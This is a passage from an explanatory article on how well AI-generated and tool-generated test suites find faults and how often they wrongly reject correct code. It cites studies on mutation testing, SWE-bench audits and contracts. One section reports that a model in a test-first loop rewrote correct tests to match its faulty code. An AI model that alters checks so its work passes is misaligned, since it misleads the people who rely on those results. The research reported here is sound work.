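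Exposure to the examples explains only part of that difference. The unseen cases also covered requirements that the examples left out, and many of the finished agents crashed or ran out of time. The tasks on improving an existing agent allow a fairer comparison, because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Even so, on two tasks studied in more detail, agents with two examples scored about 30 points higher on unseen cases than agents with none.

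The evaluation of those improvements also used the version with the best score on the visible cases. A score can guide this choice even if the author never reads the test behind it. Wu and colleagues therefore count a test as exposed if its pass or fail verdict influences which version survives. They also separate hiding a test from having a different mind write it:

| How the test comes about | Hidden from the code's author? | Separate reading of the task? |
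|---|---|---|
| The same model writes it in a new conversation, and it runs once at the end | Yes | No |
| Another person writes it, and the model sees the verdict after every attempt | No | Yes |
| Another person writes it, and it runs once at the end | Yes | Yes |

The last arrangement is the strongest, but the model's training data may have included a published test. Choosing a model from a different company does not guarantee a separate reading either, because both models may have been trained on the same sources. Wu and colleagues suggest checking whether the two models disagree and, where they do, whether the requirements support those cases.

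The order of work matters here too. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests before the code, but if the code fails, the model may revise both. Some tests need revision because the model's first attempt at an expected result is often wrong. But Haeri and Ghelichi, who built a similar loop with GPT-5.3-codex, found that the model could also rewrite correct tests to match faulty code. After all revisions, 72% of the programs were correct, the same share as with the simple instruction to test edge cases. The share was 100% when the tester had the written rules.

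## What do generated test suites miss?

A test suite can miss a fault because none of its inputs makes the program fail, or because one does but the test's check doesn't detect the failure. Adding tests raises the chance that some input will make the program fail, though often by less than people expect. Adding tests helps little if the checks are wrong or too loose.

### How many random tests are enough?

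Suppose a fault shows on a share p of all inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 - p, and n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 - p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds the fault is therefore

1 - (1 - p)ⁿ.

| Inputs that show the fault | Chance with 1,000 tests | Chance with 30,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 300 |
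| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.00002% | 0.0007% | 13 billion |

The last row is the branch described earlier that runs only if a 32-bit integer equals 73519.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every test passes. If a program failed on a share 3/n of its inputs, n random tests would all pass only about 5% of the time. So after n random tests all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses.

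This limit holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the program will receive in real use. For example, the version of findMax that starts from 0 fails only when every number is negative. If a tester draws lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, one list in 1,024 will trigger the fault on average, and 1,000 tests have a 62% chance of finding it. At a weather station in Antarctica, almost every list of temperatures would trigger it, so a clean run on the tester's lists puts no limit on the failure rate there.

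Tests from search tools don't meet the condition either. EvoSuite and Pynguin build new tests from earlier ones and favour those that reach new branches, so the tests are neither independent nor typical of real use. A language model may write many lists like [5, 2, 10] and none with only negative numbers, so that a thousand of its tests reveal little more than ten would. Chosen tests can also find faults far better than random ones. The single list [-5, -2, -10] exposes the fault in findMax, and Codeforces competitors' attacks on each other's programs exposed faults that the official tests had missed. But the formula can't give a failure rate from the number of chosen tests.

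The formula also assumes that the oracle detects every wrong output. If a model writes 0 as the expected result for every list of negative numbers, code that wrongly returns 0 for those lists will pass no matter how many tests are run.

### Real faults in Java projects

Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, measured how often three test generators found real mistakes by developers. The tools were Randoop, EvoSuite and the commercial product AgitarOne. The study used Defects4J, a public collection that then held 357 faults from five Java projects, each with a faulty and a fixed version of the program.

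Each tool generated its tests from the fixed version, and the researchers ran them on the faulty version. This imitated regression testing and gave the tools an advantage, because they could not copy the fault into the expected results.

| Tool | Runs per fault | Found in at least one run | Found in more than half the runs | Found in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 10 | 145 | 83 | 38 |
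| AgitarOne | 1 | 130 | – | – |
| Randoop | 10 | 93 | 54 | 28 |

Together the tools found 199 of the 357 faults (56%), but only 19.9% of the individual test suites found one. The averages for the five projects imply that a single run of EvoSuite found about 82 faults, while ten runs with different random choices found 145. A developer who ran it only once would therefore have missed many faults it could find.

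Of the 158 faults that all the tools missed, 37% were in code that the tools never ran. For the other 63%, at least one test ran some of the faulty code, but no test failed. Similarly, the input [5, 2, 10] runs the findMax that starts from 0 without exposing its fault.

Results also varied by project. EvoSuite found an average of 43 of the 106 faults in Commons Math, a mathematics library, but only 12 of the 133 in the Closure compiler. Its tests covered 78% of the relevant code in Commons Math and 35% in Closure. Shamshiri and colleagues attribute the low coverage to Closure's many private methods, which tests can't call directly.

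The developers' own tests found all 357 faults because Defects4J includes only faults that a developer's test exposed, so the study doesn't compare the tools with people. Gay's *Detecting Real Faults in the Gson Library Through Search-Based Unit Test Generation* reports a similar rate for EvoSuite, which found seven of 16 real faults in another Java library.

Language models can use information that these tools ignore. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the description of each of 29 real bugs in Python projects, along with the patch that fixed it, and asked for one test per bug. The model's tests found 20 of the bugs and the projects' existing tests found five, although the two sets of tests had similar coverage across the wider study. The comparison favored the model, because people had written the existing tests without the descriptions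 or patches, but the model still missed nine bugs even with that help.

### Hard faults in code written by models

Developers increasingly use language models to write both code and its tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou et al., 2026) examines how well coverage and mutation scores work as guides when they do.

Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. Half of the task descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or otherwise defective. The output of 73,785 programs differed from the reference solution's on at least one test. Many of these faults were easy to detect, and 16% showed up on more than 99% of the tests. The researchers discarded the faults that showed up on at least a quarter of the tests, then kept the remaining one that was hardest to detect for each combination of task and model,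 which left 6,066 faults.

A language model wrote a pool of tests for each faulty program. The researchers then picked tests from the pool at random, keeping each one that raised a chosen measure, until the selection scored as high as the whole pool. They did this 100 times for each fault and measure. The averages across models and benchmarks were:

| Measure used to choose the tests | Faults that some input triggered | Faults that a test also recognised |
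|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 2% |

No measure was consistently best, and in some cases choosing by any of them was hardly better than choosing at random. The bigger problem was that when an input made the program go wrong, every test still passed about 19 times out of 20.

The model had seen the faulty code when it wrote the tests, which often leads to wrong expected results, as described earlier. The generator may have made this worse, because it runs each test and sends any errors back to the model for correction, up to five times (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026, *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*). As with CoverUp, these corrections can replace a correct expected result with a wrong one.

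Hamidi and colleagues checked how much the code had misled the model by keeping the inputs that triggered a fault, hiding the code and asking for new expected results based on the task description. In the suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%, but most of the triggered faults still went unnoticed. The largest gain, from 1% to 28.6%, was for programs by GPT-5-mini on one benchmark.

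The suites chosen by coverage did not improve. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because the new assertions left the inputs unchanged, but the inputs in the mutation suites were unchanged too. Their explanation therefore doesn't account for the difference between the two kinds of suite, and the coverage result is hard to interpret.

These low rates are for faults chosen because they are hard to trigger, so an ordinary mistake by a model would be easier to catch. The experiment shows that a suite can reach the highest coverage available from its pool and still miss nearly all of the hard-to-trigger faults.

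Testing on well-known programming problems may also make test generators look better than they are. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, asked eight models for tests of programs from a public collection, then changed one line in each program and asked again in a new session. Branch coverage fell from 76% to 61%. One program counted the different strings in its input and was changed to ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected result of 10, although the changed code would return 9.

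More than 99% of the tests that failed on a changed program passed on the original. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on memorized programs. But some of the fall in coverage may come from how the researchers selected programs. They kept only those whose first set of tests all passed, so a second set would probably have done worse even if the programs hadn't changed.

### Test suites written from a specification

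There is little for a test suite to miss in a small function. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the larger task of writing complete test suites for 165 command-line applications. The agents received a detailed specification but no code.

The applications come from ProgramBench, the benchmark described earlier in which agents rebuild existing programs. Each application has a reference program and a reference test suite, and the median suite has 679 tests. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the specifications from these tests, and the researchers had it revise them until few of the errors in trial programs and tests came from the specifications. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

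The researchers then made mutants that each break one requirement:

1. For each section of the specification, choose up to six reference tests.
2. For each chosen test, have an agent change the reference program so that this test fails and, if possible, all the others still pass.
3. Keep the three best mutants per section, and have an agent narrow their effects where necessary.
4. Discard a mutant if its chosen test does not detect it or if more than 20% of the other tests do.

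This produced an average of 74 mutants per application, and for 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test detects the fault. The agent had to change the program's logic rather than make it fail only on the values in the test. For example, one mutant of a program that manages network names keeps only the first of several domains, whatever the domains are called.

Only valid tests, which the reference program passes, count towards the mutation score, because a test that every program fails would otherwise detect every mutant. The agents also wrote their own programs from the same specifications, and the researchers checked those programs with the reference tests.

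| Model | Mutants detected | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The two best models wrote mostly correct programs and mostly valid tests from the specifications, but their test suites still accepted nearly half of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. However, the scores don't show how often an agent's tests would catch faults in its own program, because the mutants are not the agents' own mistakes.

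#### Why access to the reference program did not help

An agent might avoid writing a test when it is unsure of the right output. To check this explanation, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reference program as well as the specification, so it could run any input and see the correct output. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. They tried this with only one model.

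This model therefore missed mutants because it had not tried the inputs that would reveal them or had not checked the outputs closely enough, not because it lacked correct answers. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, by contrast, many tests had suitable inputs but did not detect the wrong output. The results probably differ because the models were given a faulty program in one study and a long, precise specification in the other.

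One example comes from ast-grep, a program that searches code for patterns. According to the specification, its `run` command accepts several paths, and one mutant ignores every path after the first. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that searched two files, a.js and b.js, and detected that results from b.js were missing. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were valid and exercised the main feature, but each searched only one file, so they could not reveal this fault.

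The number of possible combinations of options grows quickly. A program with 20 on-off options has 190 pairs of options and 1,140 sets of three. A test suite can try every option separately and still leave nearly all of these combinations untested.

Claude Opus 5 also missed combinations. Another mutant of ast-grep fails to find `await` expressions in JavaScript, but only when the user gives no path and the program searches the current folder. Opus tested `await` in Python and other patterns in JavaScript, each time with a named file. A third mutant writes a script for the wrong command shell. Opus tested this feature, but checked only that the script was long and contained certain commands, which was also true of the wrong script.

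#### How much does the size of the suite matter?

Claude Opus 5's test suites were about 9% smaller than the reference suites, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were about 80% smaller. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from low to the highest level tested increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5% and its cost per application from $0.45 to $2.40.

Suite size can't fully explain why generated tests miss mutants, since Opus wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. The reference suites detected every mutant, but that is not a fair standard, because the researchers built each mutant around a reference test and discarded any mutant that its test did not detect.

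The sampling formula gives a rough idea of the reference suites' advantage. Suppose only one of 679 reference tests detects a certain mutant. A random draw of 679 tests from that suite, with repeats allowed, would miss that test 37% of the time. A separately written suite of the same size and quality could therefore score far below 100%. The agents did not draw their tests at random, so this calculation doesn't show how much of Opus's 44.5% is due to chance.

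Combining suites from different models added little. The suites from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together detected 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone in the same analysis. The other 41% survived all three suites, which suggests that the models tend to miss the same requirements.

Most software has no specification this detailed. On 30 applications with extensive official documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it was given that documentation instead of the specification. Some of the drop comes from the benchmark's design, because the specification describes every behaviour that the mutants break. Tests generated from ordinary documentation are still likely to miss more than the main results suggest.

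### Do mutants stand for real faults?

A mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also tend to detect real mistakes. Just, Jalali and colleagues examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 230,000 mutants and the 357 Java faults that Shamshiri and colleagues later used.

For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without the one test that exposed the fault. If the suite also detected more mutants with that test, they called the fault "coupled" to those mutants. In that case, a developer trying to detect more mutants might have written the test that finds the fault.

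| Relation to mutants | Real faults |
|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 (73%) |
| Not coupled, but a stronger or new kind of mutant could help | 32 (9%) |
| Not coupled, and no suitable kind of mutant is apparent | 63 (18%) |

One of the 32 faults was in a program that looked for the first dot in a name when it needed the last. These are the same dot in "a.b", so a test with that name would pass, but they differ in "a.b.c". The usual small edits, which swap operators and constants or delete statements, don't replace a search for the last dot with a search for the first.

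Just and colleagues compared 35,141 generated test suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, and mutation score correlated with fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection persisted when they compared suites only on code that both had run. These results support using mutation scores to compare test suites for the same program.

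The mutation score is much less sensitive to a single real fault. When the extra test that caught the fault did not increase statement coverage, it detected two more mutants on average, and in about 40% of cases it detected no additional ones. A developer can therefore add a test that catches a serious mistake without changing the mutation score.

Hamidi and colleagues argue that mutants are poor substitutes for language models' mistakes, because suites that matched the mutation score of the whole pool triggered only about a third of the faults. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they kept only the hardest faults, whereas Just and colleagues did not select faults by difficulty. The pools also did not always detect every mutant, so the experiment doesn't show what a suite with a perfect score would have found.

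Even a perfect score would not prove that the tests are right. Suppose a tool generates tests from the findMax that starts from 0 and records its outputs:

| Input | Recorded as the expected result | Output if ">" becomes "<" | Output if the start becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 2, 10] | 10 | **0** | 10 |
| [-5, -2, -10] | 0 | **-10** | **1** |

These two tests score two out of two because they detect both mutants, yet they require the program to return 0 as the largest element of [-5, -2, -10], when the correct answer is -2. The score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program from which the tool made the mutants. If that program is wrong, perhaps because of a misreading that also went into the tests, the tests can pass on the faulty program and fail on a corrected one.

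A score of 55.5% also does not mean that a suite would catch 55.5% of real faults, because the score depends on which mutants the researchers chose, and mutants that only one reference test detects are harder to catch than most. A surviving mutant is more informative than the score because, unless it behaves exactly like the original, it is a specific wrong program that the suite accepts, and a developer can write a test to reject it. Every survivor in *TestSuiteBench* is known to be wrong, because at least one reference test distinguishes it from the original.

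## When do generated tests reject correct work?

When a generated test fails, the mistake may be in the test. The test may use an input that the program never had to handle, check for the wrong result, or depend on a reading of the task that the user did not intend. Someone then has to find out whether the test or the program is wrong. Even a suite that rarely rejects correct programs can raise more false alarms than true ones.

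### How a low error rate produces mostly false alarms

Suppose that 5 of every 100 programs are wrong. A test suite catches 80% of the wrong ones and fails 5% of the correct ones:

| | Programs | Fail the suite | Pass the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Correct | 95 | 4.75 | 90.25 |

Of the 8.75 alarms per 100 programs, 4.75 (54%) are false. The tests flag only 5% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones, but correct programs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so most alarms are false.

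Alarms from the same suite become less reliable as programmers or language models make fewer mistakes. If 20 in 100 programs were wrong, the suite would raise 16 true alarms and 4 false ones. If only one in 100 were wrong, it would raise an average of 0.8 true alarms and 4.95 false ones.

A suite rejects a program if a single test fails, so rare mistakes in the tests add up. If each test has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a given correct program, and these chances are independent, a suite of 50 tests rejects it about 5% of the time. With a 1% chance per test, it does so about 39% of the time. Tests written without a reference solution can be wrong much more often. In the ConVerTest experiments described earlier, 9% to 16% of the tests were still wrong after filtering.

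It also takes many correct programs to show that a check rarely rejects them. Wu and colleagues describe a method that judges a patch by how much it changes the way the program runs on its tests. The method kept all 29 correct patches in one sample but rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches (8.2%). These results are compatible because, by the 3/n rule from the previous section, a method with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% could still keep all 29. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct patches with no false alarms.

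### Inputs that break the precondition

The findMax contract requires a non-empty list, so a crash on an empty list does not show that the program is wrong. A test generator can avoid such inputs only if it has the precondition.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, measured the effect of omitting the precondition. Three language models wrote conditions for Python functions from the documentation, without seeing the code. One prompt, taken from the study by Endres and colleagues, asked only for a postcondition, and the other asked for a full contract. CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool, then searched for inputs that made each function violate its conditions.

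One function returns the largest prime factor of n, where n must be greater than 1 and not prime. A postcondition from the first prompt required the result to be a prime factor of n. The postcondition passed all the tests, but when CrossHair checked the correct program against it, CrossHair reported a fault for n = 1, an input the program never had to handle.

On the HumanEval problems, 87% of GPT-5's postconditions passed the tests, which contain only valid inputs. Only 13% passed when CrossHair searched for an invalid input that they allowed or a correct output that they rejected. For full contracts, 89% passed the tests and 81% passed the CrossHair search.

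The researchers also tried to find 31 real mistakes in solutions to introductory programming tasks. They used each model's conditions with CrossHair and with Pynguin, the search-based test generator:

| Model | CrossHair, postcondition only | CrossHair, full contract | Pynguin, postcondition only | Pynguin, full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
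| CodeQwen 2.5 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 7 |

CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the 31 mistakes even with correct reference contracts, so 14 is close to the most it could have found.

One of the faulty programs converts a 24-hour time into the angles of a clock's hands, but goes wrong from 12:00 onwards. When CrossHair checked it against GPT-5's full contract, it reported the time 12:00:00, which exposes the mistake. The postcondition alone, which required every angle to be at least 0 and less than 360 degrees, could also have exposed the mistake, but with it CrossHair reported a violation at hour -1, minute -1 and second -1. The faulty and correct programs behave identically for that impossible time, so the report would have led a developer to look in the wrong place.

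Full contracts did not help Pynguin find more mistakes, because it spent much of its time trying to cover the code of the preconditions, but its alarms were more often real. The strongest reason to use full contracts is therefore to avoid false alarms, while how much they help find mistakes depends on the tool. Full contracts written by language models do not eliminate false alarms, since 10% to 12% of those contracts still allowed invalid inputs.

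#### Should a program refuse an invalid input?

Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContractEval* that a good program should refuse invalid inputs with an error. Their example is `has_dup`, a function that checks whether a list of numbers contains duplicates. If a caller passes the word "hello" by mistake, a typical program returns "true" because the letter l occurs twice, and the caller gets no sign of the mistake.

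They built tests of this kind for 364 short Python problems. A solver found inputs that break chosen requirements and meet the others. The researchers kept an input only if the reference program could process it with its own checks removed, so that a program could not pass the test through an accidental crash. Five open models then wrote programs with three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Invalid inputs refused | Programs that passed the ordinary tests |
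|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0% | 75–82% |
| Description with the input rules added | 23–41% | 71–75% |
| Input rules and examples of invalid inputs | 49–53% | 70–73% |

The two studies differ on whether the caller or the program is responsible for an invalid input. Richter and Wehrheim follow the usual meaning of a contract, in which the caller must supply a valid input and the program may do anything with an invalid one. A test that requires an error for an invalid input would then reject correct programs. Lim and colleagues require the program to check its input. In contract terms, their precondition allows every input, and their postcondition requires an error for inputs the program can't process.

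Either agreement can work, but the programmer and the tester have to use the same one. The original descriptions often leave the input rules unstated, so the 0% in the first row does not show that the programs were faulty. Richter and Wehrheim point out that Python programmers rarely validate inputs and instead expect callers to do so. Refusing invalid input is more important in a program that receives data from strangers, such as a web form, than in a function that only its author calls.

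Even written input rules can be wrong. A language model compared the reference checks for 542 problems with the problem descriptions and classified 12% as mismatched. Lim and colleagues removed those problems because their tests could have penalised programs that followed the description.

### Expected results that are wrong or too exact

A test with a valid input can still expect the wrong result. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports an unusual case involving DocType, a Java class that handles part of an XML document. Because of a configuration mistake, the test generator EvoSuite could not load another class that DocType needs, and many of the tests it generated expected the resulting error. When participants in the experiment ran these tests in a working setup, the error did not occur, so the tests failed. None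 of the participants noted the problem.

An expected result can also be correct but too exact. Suppose the task is to return the numbers that two lists share, in any order. If the reference program returns [2, 3], a test that requires exactly [2, 3] will reject [3, 2]. A test that sorts the result first will accept both. Requiring the exact wording of an error message can cause the same problem, which is why *SWE-ABS* had safeguards against tests tied to the reference patch.

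Correct work often differs from the reference. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in form from the developer's patch and some changed a different part of the program. A test that depends on how the developer fixed the problem could reject these patches even if they behave correctly.

Researchers often accept a generated test if it fails on the old code and passes on the reference patch. SWEPatchTest, another benchmark that Wu and colleagues review, shows that tests meeting this standard often misjudge other patches. The best tool's tests distinguished the old code from the reference patch in 59% of 619 tasks, but they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every wrong one in only 9% of tasks. The failures include accepting wrong patches as well as rejecting correct ones. The original benchmarks' tests, which are sometimes wrong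 too, determined which patches counted as correct.

### Requirements with more than one reading

Some rejections are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong because the task description is not precise enough to decide. Task 21 in HEx, the set of contract-writing tasks by Prasetya and colleagues, involves calculations that multiply two numbers, divide by a third and round down. Of the 24 models, only Llama 3 wrote a postcondition that passed every test. GPT-4o wrote one that failed a single test because of floating-point rounding.

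Computers store most fractions approximately, so two formulas that are equal in mathematics can give different results. In Python, `29 * 100 / 100` gives exactly 29, but `29 / 100 * 100` gives 28.999999999999996, which becomes 28 when rounded down. A contract that uses one order of operations can therefore reject the output of a program that uses the other.

The description of Task 21 did not mention precision, and neither model used exact decimal arithmetic. Prasetya and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's postcondition is arguably correct if the user tolerates small rounding errors, in which case the generated test rejected correct work.

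Documentation and code can also contradict each other. Richter and Wehrheim describe a function that approximates the square root of a number c. According to its documentation, the square of the result differs from c by less than a chosen tolerance. For c = 2 and a tolerance of 0.25, the reference program returns 1.5. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, which differs from c by exactly the tolerance, so the contracts that language models wrote from the documentation rejected the result. The developer could correct the program or change "less than" to "at most" in the documentation. The test does not show which repair is right, so Richter and Wehrheim reported the conflict to the developers of the dataset.

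Vague descriptions cause the same problem on a larger scale in SWE-bench, where they left 51 of the 77 patches in PatchDiff's manual sample undecided.

### Developers' tests reject correct work too

Developers wrote the original SWE-bench tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that these tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem described.

Many such tests remained in Verified, despite the expert review described earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

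| Flaw | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 49 |
| The tests check behaviour that the description does not mention | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

One task was to make Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, read Python's type annotations. The developer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The name does not appear in the task description, so a correct patch without it fails before any test of the diagrams can run.

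In another task, the developer's change to SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three separate problems with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct patches is one reason a model may fail, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right, the share for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4%, which assumes that none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws. Wu and colleagues note that a proper estimate would need a representative sample.

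These flaws can favour a model that has seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A programmer without that memory could write a correct patch that fails the tests.

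The Django password test from *SWE-ABS* is also flawed by OpenAI's definition, because the description does not mention integer passwords. Yu and colleagues, however, counted the patches that failed the test as wrong. The two groups disagree about how much a programmer should infer from the description, and more tests would not resolve that disagreement.

### Who settles a disagreement?

The person who knows what the program is for, such as its maintainer or customer, has the best claim to decide whether rejected work is correct. Benchmark researchers usually can't ask that person, so they pay other programmers to judge. The audit of SWE-bench Verified needed at least 828 individual reviews.

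When OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken. Another count, in which AI agents could run the tests and inspect the code and a researcher made the final decision, came to 200. Broken tasks also include those whose tests accept incomplete work, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

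In a company, the engineers who wrote the code can judge whether a failing test has found a real bug. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes automatically generated tests that are meant to fail if a proposed code change contains a bug. The researchers analysed 22,126 of these tests and used fixed rules and language models to screen out likely false alarms, which reduced human review by 70%. They reported 41 possible bugs to engineers, who confirmed eight, including four that would have caused serious failures.

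About four in five reports therefore did not lead to a confirmed bug, even after screening. If each report took an engineer 15 minutes, all 41 would take about ten hours, which may be worth spending if it prevents four serious failures. The same success rate would be much harder to accept for bugs that hardly matter.

Prasetya and colleagues argue that wrong rejections are less dangerous than wrong acceptances. A false alarm leads the developer to investigate and correct the contract, so the alarm does not return, whereas a wrong acceptance can go unnoticed. This assumes that somebody investigates. When a coding agent uses generated tests to choose among its own patches, a correct patch that fails may be discarded without anyone examining it. In one such experiment reviewed by Wu and colleagues, 47.8% of the patches that passed the generated tests also passed the benchmark's tests, but the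 generated tests had rejected 80% of the patches that would have passed the benchmark.

### Better coverage, but no more faults found

Fraser and colleagues ran two experiments on how well people correct generated tests, with a total of 97 people, most of them computer science students. Participants had one hour to test a Java class to which the researchers had added five faults. Some participants wrote all the tests themselves, and others started with tests from EvoSuite.

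EvoSuite took its expected results from the faulty class. The participants had to compare these results with the documentation, correct the wrong ones and add any tests they thought were missing. In the second experiment, each of the 48 participants tested one class with EvoSuite and another without it. These were the averages:

| Class | Branch coverage, EvoSuite / by hand | Faults found out of five, EvoSuite / by hand | Tests that rejected the correct class, EvoSuite / by hand |
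|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 82% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.58 | 10.5 / 1.6 |
| Rational | 83% / 82% | 1.92 / 1.17 | 5.1 / 9.5 |
| DocType | 81% / 27% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 2.1 |
| ArrayIntList | 79% / 50% | 0.75 / 0.08 | 2.5 / 1.8 |

EvoSuite greatly increased coverage of three of the four classes, but no difference in the number of faults found was statistically significant. Fault detection also did not improve in the first experiment. Mutation scores rose for some classes and fell for others.

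The last column counts wrong rejections that remained at the end of the hour. For three classes, EvoSuite users had more of them than people who wrote their own tests, by a wide margin for Option. For Rational, the people who wrote their own tests had more, so working by hand did not prevent the problem.

In the first experiment, the inputs in EvoSuite's initial tests for Option could have revealed an average of three of the five faults if the participants had corrected every wrong expected result, but the participants found an average of only 0.38. Reading the tests also took time. Participants testing Rational spent about three minutes on each generated test and began to make substantial changes to the suite only after 20 to 30 minutes.

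The participants did not know the code and had only an hour, so a class's own developers might correct the tests faster. The second experiment also had only 12 people per method for each class, which may have been too few to detect a real benefit. In ArrayIntList, the faults made even basic operations fail. Most people working by hand found no faults, while EvoSuite users found 0.75 on average. Fraser and colleagues suggest that EvoSuite may have done better because it makes no assumptions about how a list should behave.
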